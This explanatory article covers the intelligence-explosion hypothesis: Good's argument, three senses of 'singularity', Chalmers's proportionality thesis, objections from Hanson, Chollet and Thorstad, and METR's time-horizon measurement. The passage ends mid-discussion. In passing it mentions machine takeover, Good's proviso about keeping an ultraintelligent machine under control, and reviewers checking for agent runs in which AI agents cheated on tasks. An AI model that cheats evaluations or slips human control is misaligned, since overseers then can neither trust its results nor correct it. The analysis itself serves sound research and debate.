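# The intelligence explosion: could AI systems out-engineer people and leave them dependent on machine progress?

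## What is an intelligence explosion, and where does the idea come from?

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems improving AI. Designing these systems takes intelligence, so a better system can help design its successor, which can help more with the next one. If each round brings a large enough gain in a short enough time, progress speeds up by itself, and human engineers may no longer be able to contribute to it or even follow it.

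The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument for an intelligence explosion its classic form in 1965. For decades it interested mainly futurists, novelists and a few computer scientists. It became a practical concern when AI companies set out to automate their own research and development (R&D). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" that packs years of advances into months or less. This definition is based on speed. It does not require machines to reach a particular level of intelligence, and it allows for people doing part of the work. It is also rather loose, and Chan and colleagues concede in a note that a precise test is tricky to write.

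The paper appeared in September 2026, and its 22 authors include builders of frontier AI and some of its best-known critics. *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) highlights the roles of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The economist Anton Korinek lists the University of Virginia and Anthropic as affiliations. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the groundwork for today's neural networks, and Andrew Barto did the same for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Dawn Song, Sheila McIlraith, Jeff Clune, Philip Torr and Thore Graepel are academic computer scientists, and Hilary Greaves is a philosopher at Oxford. The others work mostly on AI policy and forecasting: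 Alan Chan, Christoph Winter, Sören Mindermann, Sam Manning, Samuel Hammond, Girish Sastry, Ben Bariach, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. None of the 22 lists Google or Meta as an affiliation.

The company scientists can see evidence that outsiders cannot, but their employers stand to gain when investors believe AI is about to become far more powerful. The 22 authors say an intelligence explosion is possible, but they express considerable uncertainty and do not predict one.

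### Good's argument of 1965

Good spent much of the Second World War at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, alongside Alan Turing, and worked there with some of the first electronic computers. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, traces the argument to a later job. In 1960 IBM asked Good to assess the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network that learned simple visual patterns. Good thought such networks as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine, and began giving talks on the subject in 1962. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, then fitted the argument into one short paragraph. Its steps are:

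1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

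The argument depends mostly on the move from the third step to the fourth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good left implicit the repetition in which the first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. Being better than people does not guarantee this, because a machine might beat every human designer and still fail to design anything better than itself, or each improvement might be smaller than the last and take longer to find. Since Good, philosophers have restated the argument formally to make such premises explicit.

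The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, because making people in the usual way is easier. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, it was "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. This was a guess about how intelligence grows with spending.

As Barrat notes, writers who quote the paragraph often drop the proviso at its end. The machine would have to explain to people how to control it, which Good did not expect them to work out for themselves. This is an odd condition, because people would need the machine's cooperation to learn how to make it cooperate. Good was still hopeful in 1965, and opened the paper by saying that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction",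 since international competition would keep people from stopping a takeover by machines.

Parts of the argument are older than the 1965 paper. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes 1949 lectures in which the mathematician John von Neumann described a critical level of complexity for machines that build other machines. Below that level, each machine can produce only simpler ones. Above it, each can produce machines more complex than itself, and the process can become "explosive". Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and Good described the loop itself in 1959, six years before he named it an "intelligence explosion". Von Neumann's version is more careful in one respect, because it allows for each generation of machines to be simpler than the last.

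### Three things called "the singularity"

Popular writers call all this "the singularity" or "the technological singularity", a name that covers at least three separate claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, distinguished them in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of them is Good's feedback loop, although Good never used the word "singularity".

The second is a limit on prediction. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that the arrival of minds greater than human ones would be a point where "our models must be discarded". He compared it to an earlier change in evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that did this much faster still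 would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals, and people could not foresee what it would do. According to Vinge, science-fiction writers were the first to feel this difficulty, as "an opaque wall across the future". He described four ways such minds could arise: AI, large computer networks, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

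Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, gave the word a third sense: a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. The cause here is exponential growth across many technologies, which Kurzweil, an inventor, traced back through history and even through biological evolution. On Kurzweil's estimate the rate of progress doubles every decade. Ten years at twice the rate of the year 2000, ten more at four times that rate, and so on up to 1,024 times, add up to roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress in the twenty-first century. The curve becomes extremely steep, but there is no break in it. Growth rates "will still be finite", Kurzweil wrote, and people merge with their technology instead of falling behind it. (Kurzweil also reprints Good's famous paragraph, and stops just short of the proviso.)

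Any one of these claims can hold while the other two fail. AI systems that design new AI systems to do the same tasks at a lower price would form a feedback loop of the kind Good described. Yet people might forecast its results quite well, and it could begin abruptly after years of stagnation instead of following a smooth curve. If geneticists found a way to raise human intelligence far beyond its present range, but could not repeat the increase, the future would be unpredictable in Vinge's sense without an intelligence explosion. Computer chips improved exponentially for decades while human engineers led the design work, so a curve like Kurzweil's does not require machines that surpass people.

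The strong forms of these claims contradict each other. Yudkowsky gave the example of someone who predicts the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts Vinge's view that nobody can make such predictions. It also contradicts the strong form of Good's view, that progress would depart from the old trend once better designers took over. A chart of smooth historical growth is therefore poor evidence for a feedback loop.

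Mathematicians also use "singularity" for a point where a value grows beyond every limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Some equations for self-improving AI behave in the same way, with capability passing every finite level before a fixed date. This is called a finite-time singularity, and it is a property of the mathematical model. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite; the equation would stop matching reality some time before that date.

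### How companies build a frontier model

Good wrote of one machine designing another. In practice, a company produces a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI systems of its day) through a long sequence of tasks, and AI can contribute to many of them.

The work starts with ideas, such as a change to the structure of the neural network, a new source of data, or a better way to reward good answers. Engineers turn the ideas into code and run experiments, mostly on models much smaller than the final one, because trying every idea at full size would cost far too much. The company combines the changes that worked and commits a large stock of chips to one long training run, during which the network adjusts billions of internal numbers as it learns to predict text and other data. Such runs can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Further training, called post-training,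 turns the result into a useful assistant or agent. In mathematics and programming, the model attempts problems, a computer checks the attempts, and the model learns from those that succeeded. Finally, the company tests the model and deploys it, often to its own staff first.

AI can most readily take over the parts of AI development that consist of reading, reasoning and writing. It can propose ideas, write and correct code, choose the next experiment and interpret the last one, and generate practice problems and data for post-training. Ord mentions two small examples, the use of AI in 2016 to find better algorithms for training neural networks and in 2022 to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the main arithmetic in such networks. AI can shorten the long training run only indirectly, by discovering a method that needs less calculation for the same result. Replacing the people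 who work on the run directly saves little time, because there are few of them and most of the run is computation.

Once a company deploys a new model, it can use that model to help develop the next one, which completes the loop. The time each loop takes is called the generation time. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly, including cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fade. By that definition, recursive self-improvement is already under way, and an intelligence explosion is one possible outcome.

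The loop could matter so much because it might add the equivalent of millions of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of output every day. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of human researchers at frontier companies. The calculation assumes AI systems that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's models. It doesn't estimate how much useful work so many researchers could do at once.

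### Software gains and hardware gains

An AI system can improve through gains in hardware or software. Hardware gains mean better chips or more of them. Software gains, as Chan and colleagues use the term, cover nearly everything else: algorithms, data, code, and the way a company organises its research. A software gain might let the same chips train a more capable model or run more copies of an existing one.

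In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) split the hardware side in two, which gives three loops with very different delays. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and data, and the main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which factories must then adopt and produce in quantity. Production can start within weeks of a new design, but replacing the existing stock takes many months. Based on the growth in sales at the chip designer NVIDIA, Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist. In the third loop, robots and AI build more chip factories, and a new factory takes years.

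Software loops run faster because nobody has to build anything physical. A company can copy a finished model onto chips it already owns and assign it to research the same day. Some improvements avoid even the three-month wait for a new training run, because post-training can upgrade an existing model much faster. Davidson and colleagues also expect software research to be the first of the three to be fully automated. It happens entirely on computers, and AI companies have detailed records of their own work to train on. By contrast, much knowledge of chip-making passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, and building factories requires advanced robots.

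For these reasons, recent work concentrates on a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms, data and code drive all the progress while the stock of chips stays fixed. But a loop with a short delay can still be weak. If a company went round the software loop four times a year but gained less each time, progress would still fade. Davidson and colleagues add that a weak software loop would not rule out an explosion. Gains in chip design, and later in chip production, could add to the software gains until the combination was strong enough to cause one, although this kind of explosion would probably build up more gradually and involve more companies and countries.

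## Is Good's argument sound?

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument in *The Singularity* (2010) with every premise explicit, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise they reject.

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

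1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be superintelligence soon after.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long.

Chalmers attaches the words "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. A defeater is anything that keeps capable systems from using their ability to build better ones, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or the machines themselves might choose not to continue.

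In Chalmers's version of the argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. The argument could therefore be sound even if nothing happened that Chan and colleagues would call an intelligence explosion, which they define as years of progress happening within months. To get a faster result, Chalmers separately assumes that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

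Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to copy what it does. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. In 2010, Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

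The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot extend the method to produce geniuses. Copying a brain has the same drawback, because a more exact copy would be no more intelligent than the original. With machine learning, however, engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and they would probably go on doing so after the system reached the human level. To reject this premise, a critic has to hold that human intelligence lies at the limit of what is possible, or of what people can build, and either would be quite a coincidence.

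### The proportionality premise

The third premise contains Good's own step. Chalmers supports it with a proof by induction, in which each case implies the next. Suppose the first AI+ exceeds its makers in intelligence by a certain ratio. If every system that exceeds its maker by that ratio can build a successor that exceeds it by the same ratio, the sequence eventually exceeds any level, including superintelligence.

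The argument depends on that "if", which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose human designers score 100 on some scale of intelligence and build a first AI+ that scores 110. The table compares a steady gain of 10% per generation with Chalmers's cautionary case, in which each gain is half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on).

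| Generation | Gain stays at 10% | Gain halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 4 | 146.4 | 119.9 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

With a steady 10% gain, the score passes a hundred times the human level at the 49th generation. With halving gains, it never gets beyond about 121.4. Every machine in that column is more intelligent than its maker, as Good said, but none is more than about a fifth more intelligent than people. The score can also grow without limit even as the gains shrink. If the gains run 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the generation), the score eventually passes any given level, but it takes more than 600 generations to double.

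Chalmers agrees that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he argues that the premise only has to hold for one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. He adds that even if returns diminish, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

The positive evidence is thin, though. Chalmers observes that small differences between human designers seem to make large differences to what they design, and compares Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds two faults with this example. First, it comes from a single moment at the very start of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so it cannot show that gains continue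 over a long series of improvements. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but far worse at designing computers, and it is not obvious that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small.

Thorstad is right about the example. It lets us imagine the proportionality thesis being true, but a claim about dozens of generations needs evidence about how returns change from one generation to the next.

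### Evidence from evolution and chess

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) looks for such evidence. It focuses on the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much problem-solving ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

Yudkowsky illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split further atoms. The reaction grows if the average number of new neutrons per neutron, k, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, and without that delay the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Yudkowsky doesn't offer this as evidence about AI, but it shows that the time each round takes can matter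 as much as the return on it.

The evidence for a high return comes from human evolution. Natural selection worked on the brains of human ancestors by the same blind procedure for millions of years. If intelligence became steeply harder to improve, each advance should have taken far longer than the one before. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It didn't require an enormous brain either, since a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Steady selection apparently produced gains that were steady or faster. Yudkowsky then imagines a mind that does the work of improving itself. As it gets more intelligent, it also gets better at making improvements, so its progress accelerates.

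Yudkowsky also thinks intelligence could go well beyond the human level. People program computers with brains that evolved for making bows and arrows and outwitting other people, and most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

The fossil argument is suggestive but rough. Yudkowsky calls the comparison of time spans "incredibly oversimplified" and accepts that the pressure on human ancestors to become more intelligent was probably rising, which could hide diminishing returns. Evolution also almost certainly faced a different curve of returns from the one AI engineers face. The argument still counts against the strong claim that every further step in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware.

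Computer chess gives evidence on both sides. Searching further ahead takes exponentially more computing power, because the number of possible positions multiplies with every move, and exponential growth in computing power raises a program's rating at only a steady pace. This is the usual argument for what Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle", in which each reinvestment brings so little improvement that the process soon stops. But better programs greatly reduced the computing power needed. IBM's Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on a desktop processor running at 2.4 billion. Yudkowsky concludes that history contains no single law of returns on thinking, and that choosing a favorite past curve can't settle the question.

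### Hanson's objection: one project against an economy

The economist Robin Hanson had already contested this picture in a long exchange of essays with Yudkowsky in late 2008, since collected. Yudkowsky thought one AI project might improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else. Hanson held that progress comes from many small innovations spread across an economy, and that a newcomer gains most of its power from what others have already discovered and adds only a little.

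Yudkowsky's 2013 paper gives the reasoning behind a position of this kind, which it attributes roughly to Hanson, though he had not confirmed the summary. In this argument, the world economy has grown more or less exponentially for many decades because many clever people keep inventing things and reinvesting the proceeds, and AI running on silicon would not obviously change that pattern. An early AI system would be one contributor alongside more than seven billion people, so the whole world's research would improve AI much faster than any such system could improve itself.

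Hanson also expected fast growth. An earlier paper of Hanson's predicted that once machines took over the world economy's work, the economy would double every month to every year. The disagreement was over whether many firms and countries would grow together at that pace or a single project would pull away from the rest.

Yudkowsky's main reply is that farming, science and computers all gave people more to invest, but nobody could spend the proceeds on larger brains or faster neurons. AI systems can make the equivalent investment in themselves, so their growth should be much faster than anything in human history. Yudkowsky adds that large groups of people combine their abilities badly. Garry Kasparov, for example, once beat "The World", a large team of opponents, at chess.

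The way companies now build frontier models partly supports both views. A new model combines many separate improvements, as Hanson would expect, and runs on chips that other firms make. But one company can collect those improvements in a single system and run a very large number of copies, giving the company a bigger share of the world's research effort than any one inventor has had. Hanson's objection therefore bears more on who would lead an intelligence explosion than on whether one could happen.

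### Chollet's objection: intelligence needs a situation

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, attacked an earlier assumption, that intelligence belongs to a single mind, which can increase it on its own. The summary of his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, describes a brain as one piece of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Chollet argues that the environment, not the brain, currently limits human intelligence, and that most of this intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation.

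One of Chollet's arguments relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Chollet took this to mean that general intelligence does not exist, and that any intelligence, whether an octopus's or a human's, is specialized for its own way of life.

Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His reply to the theorem compares three ways of predicting coin flips. A forecaster who always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one particular bent coin and poor for most others. A second forecaster uses Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. This comes to about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75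 tails, and the rule adapts to any coin with a fixed bias. A human forecaster can also notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads.

None of the three beats guessing on purely random sequences, but in a world that contains patterns, each is more general than the one before. The theorem covers "all possible problems", almost all of which have no pattern, whereas real problems usually do. Human intelligence has also worked outside the conditions it evolved for, as when people walked on the Moon. So the theorem gives no reason to think that human intelligence is as general as intelligence can get.

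Chollet's point about civilisation is harder to answer. He observed that no single human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than its own (Mind Matters, 2018). Any progress towards that has come from many people working together, with tools and knowledge from earlier generations. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, similarly distinguish "intelligence", which is what a single mind is capable of, from "techne", a broader power to solve problems that can also draw on tools. A machine that raised its own intelligence would not automatically raise its techne.

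MIRI answers this with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017. People learn the board game Go from teachers and centuries of recorded games, and no one who reinvented the game alone could beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself for three days, and became far stronger than any person. So a single system can sometimes rebuild knowledge that took a civilisation centuries to develop. But Go has exact rules, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. AI research is partly like this, because it happens on computers and many results are easy to score, but a serious experiment can occupy a large stock of chips for weeks. Language models also have an advantage that Chollet's lone brain lacks, because training on the written record gives them much of civilisation's knowledge at the outset.

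Chollet's remaining argument is that science already improves itself. Discoveries lead to better instruments, computers and methods, which help scientists make further discoveries, and the number of scientists has grown enormously. Yet Chollet thinks scientific progress has been linear. On this argument, there is little reason to expect an explosion from a smaller feedback loop inside an AI company when such a large one has not produced one.

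Yudkowsky largely accepts the observation. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but it is doubtful whether the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. What this implies for AI depends on the cause, and Yudkowsky mentions two possibilities. Adding researchers may dilute the average contribution, for social reasons such as the difficulty of organising them, or later discoveries may be harder than earlier ones. If the problem is organisation, AI systems might do much better, because copies of one model can share what they know more easily than people can. If the discoveries themselves are harder, AI researchers will face the same difficulty, and Chollet's comparison with science is a fair warning. In either case, the comparison leaves out the part of the loop that Yudkowsky stressed against Hanson, the upgrading of the researchers themselves,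 which science has not yet made possible.

### Thorstad's objection: the growth would have to last

Thorstad is willing to grant a good deal, including that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. The target is the amount of growth that writers such as Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom go on to predict. On their view, intelligence has to accelerate and keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

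- The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence, and showing that such growth is physically possible is not enough.
- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
- One bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a procedure becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth stays as it was, the whole runs only ten times faster.
- Physical limits eventually bind. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across.
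- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

Thorstad uses a famous model from 1960 to show how badly a fast trend can mislead. The model was a curve fitted to the accelerating growth of world population, and it implied that the number of people would become infinite in 2026 if that growth continued. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

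Thorstad criticises Bostrom even more sharply. In a 2014 book, Bostrom modelled intelligence growing to infinity in 18 months, assuming that each improvement gets easier as a system becomes more intelligent. He cited Moore's law as support, treating progress in computer chips as the result of roughly constant research effort. But Thorstad points out that research effort had risen many times over, which suggests that improvements were getting harder.

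Most of the five objections have replies. Physical limits exist, but Chalmers sees little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near them, so growth could go a long way before reaching them. Bottlenecks matter only if they slow progress early. Thorstad compares finding new ideas to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, which leaves the harder ones no matter who is fishing. That is correct, but a growing number of researchers can still produce more ideas each year even as ideas get harder to find. If AI progress adds AI researchers, the outcome depends on whether the research workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find.

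The demand for extraordinary evidence weighs heavily against extraordinary claims such as Bostrom's 18 months to infinity, or a machine as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. It weighs less against the more modest definition that Chan and colleagues use. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge, and sets aside some weaker economic claims about AI and growth as contentious but worth serious consideration. A burst of progress that fades after a few years could still change the world a great deal, and it would be consistent with all five of Thorstad's reasons.

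### Intelligence has no agreed scale

Thorstad's fifth reason raises a problem for both sides. It is unclear what it would mean for one machine to be even twice as intelligent as another. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, an increase of about 33 million times, but Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent as a result.

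Researchers disagree about what to measure. Many count the kinds of task a system can perform. Chollet, in later work that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new abilities. Under this definition, a system that needs less data and computing power to reach the same skill is more intelligent. The two definitions could rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders.

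Chalmers avoids this part of the problem by dropping the word "intelligence". The argument works for any ability that helps its owner build systems with more of the same ability, and programming is a natural candidate. If programming ability explodes, other abilities will rise with it to the extent that they are linked to it or that better programmers can build systems that have them. Chalmers expects the link to be stronger for calculation than for wisdom. The argument therefore allows for an explosion in programming ability that leaves political judgement roughly unchanged.

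Even if people agree on which ability to measure, whether it grows linearly or exponentially can depend on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly over the years. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every ten years is therefore improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in strength, and both descriptions are correct for the same games.

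This weakens part of Thorstad's evidence. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. He then invites defenders of the singularity to name a measure that shows exponential gains. For chess and Go, playing strength is such a measure. But it doesn't help the defenders much, because they would still have to show that the measure tracks the ability to design better AI, and winning at chess doesn't track that ability.

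The proportionality thesis has the same weakness, as Chalmers concedes. In the steady column of the table, scores rise by 10% a generation, from 100 to 110, 121 and 133.1. On a logarithmic scale, these scores become 2, 2.041, 2.083 and 2.124. The gains now shrink from about 2.07% to 2.03% and then 1.99%, so the thesis is false on this scale, even though the machines are the same and still go on to pass every level. Chalmers responds by admitting only scales that match people's intuitive sense of intelligence. That is reasonable, but intuition is a poor guide to whether a machine far beyond people is ten times or a thousand times more intelligent.

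Any claim that depends on the shape of the curve is therefore unreliable until someone justifies the scale. This includes claims that progress is linear or exponential, that returns are increasing or diminishing, and that one system is 10% better than another. Chollet's claim that scientific progress is linear needs the same justification.

Good's claim that machines could come to surpass every human designer does not depend on the choice of scale, because a system that is better than another at designing AI is better on every scale that preserves the order. Ord shows that a finite-time singularity on one such scale is usually a singularity on the others too. For example, if a quantity grows beyond every limit before a fixed date, so does its logarithm. The same reasoning applies to slower growth that eventually passes every level.

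The exceptions are pairs of scales in which one has a ceiling and the other does not. Suppose a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes, until by some date it makes none. The average time between its mistakes goes to infinity, while the share of tasks it gets right reaches 100%. Ord warns that the time horizon, the length of task an AI system completes half the time, behaves somewhat like the time between mistakes. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect performance on the kinds of task in the test. The system could still lack creativity or be poor at learning on the job, and another system could be much more capable.

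Comparisons of speed also remain valid, because they rescale time rather than ability. Ord imagines AI making research ten times faster without altering its course. A level of ability that people alone would have needed ten years to reach would then arrive in one, whether the scale is Elo, strength or anything else that keeps the same order. Chan and colleagues use a definition of this type, which is an advantage over definitions that require machines to be some multiple of human intelligence. But it requires an estimate of how fast people would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe directly once AI is part of the work.

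## Do AI systems learn faster than people, and can they already out-engineer them?

Good's argument begins with a machine that beats people at every intellectual task. The AI systems of late 2026 are much more uneven. They finish many programming jobs faster than skilled engineers and have solved famous problems in mathematics, but they do badly at some research that trained people can do. How much of AI development they can take over depends on which abilities the work needs.

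### Learning per example and learning per day

AlphaGo Zero played millions of games of Go in three days of practice, more than a person could play in many lifetimes. It needed far more games than people do to learn, but far less time. Language models follow the same pattern. A child can hold a conversation after hearing some tens of millions of words. A frontier model trains on trillions of words, but it finishes in months, with a working knowledge of law, chemistry and most programming languages.

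Which measure matters depends on how hard it is to get examples. In programming and mathematics, computers can produce and mark practice problems almost without limit, so even a system that needs many examples can progress quickly. When each example is a patient, a factory or a training run lasting months, it helps to learn a lot from a few cases.

Once training is over, machines have an advantage that people lack entirely. A surgeon spends years acquiring a skill, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. A company trains a model once, and every copy has the skill at the same moment. (Every copy also has the same blind spots, so a second copy is a poor substitute for a second opinion.)

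AI agents are also typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR attributes this largely to agents taking fewer steps, since they often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

Running many copies of an AI system in parallel helps only with work that can be split into parts that don't depend on each other. METR gives the example of 1,000 mathematics problems that would each take a person an hour. A thousand copies could solve them all in about the time one copy needs for one problem. Debugging a complicated system is harder to split up, because each repair can reveal a fault that nobody could have looked for earlier.

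Language models have also read far more widely than any person could. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls asking Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, only two years earlier why models that knew so much had not made discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields. By November 2026 they had done so in mathematics, producing hundreds of important results that leading researchers had sought for decades.

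### Where people have had the advantage

People still learn from fewer examples than AI systems do, although the gap has narrowed in one respect. A language model can often pick up an unfamiliar format or an invented rule from two or three examples in its instructions, with no further training. It relies on patterns from its earlier training, so this works best when the new task resembles something in the training data.

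Learning on the job is a larger difference. A new engineer gets more useful for months by learning how the company's code works, which shortcuts failed last year and whom to ask. The billions of numbers inside a deployed model normally stay fixed until its developer trains it again. An agent can keep notes and read them later, but they contain only what it wrote down. AI companies partly make up for this by replacing their models often. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Each new version improves every copy at once, but the improvement is general and does not include what an employee would have learned about a particular project.

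People have also been better at choosing which problems matter, though the evidence here is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems sometimes predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would work and which next step in a project was worth taking. Both tasks involve judging options that somebody has already written down. METR set a harder test by asking models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before. These findings are hard to reconcile unless a design can be borderline acceptable and still not be useful to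 METR. Either way, the models improved a good deal in a year. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How METR measures engineering ability

Engineering ability is easier to measure, at least where a computer can check the result. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. "Length" here means the time a skilled person would need. It says nothing directly about how long the AI takes, or how long it can work without supervision. METR estimates the horizon as follows:

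1. METR assembles self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear criteria that a program can check.
2. It pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. They have about five years' relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
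3. Each agent tries each task six times. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve gives the chance of success as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a horizon of eight hours and *b* equal to 1 has a 50% chance on eight-hour tasks, an 80% chance on two-hour tasks and a 20% chance on 32-hour tasks. Because *h* and *b* fix the whole curve, improvement on very long tasks can flatten it, which lowers the agent's estimated 80% horizon even if the agent has become no worse at short tasks.

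GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its failure therefore came from tasks it could not do, and trying those again would not have helped.

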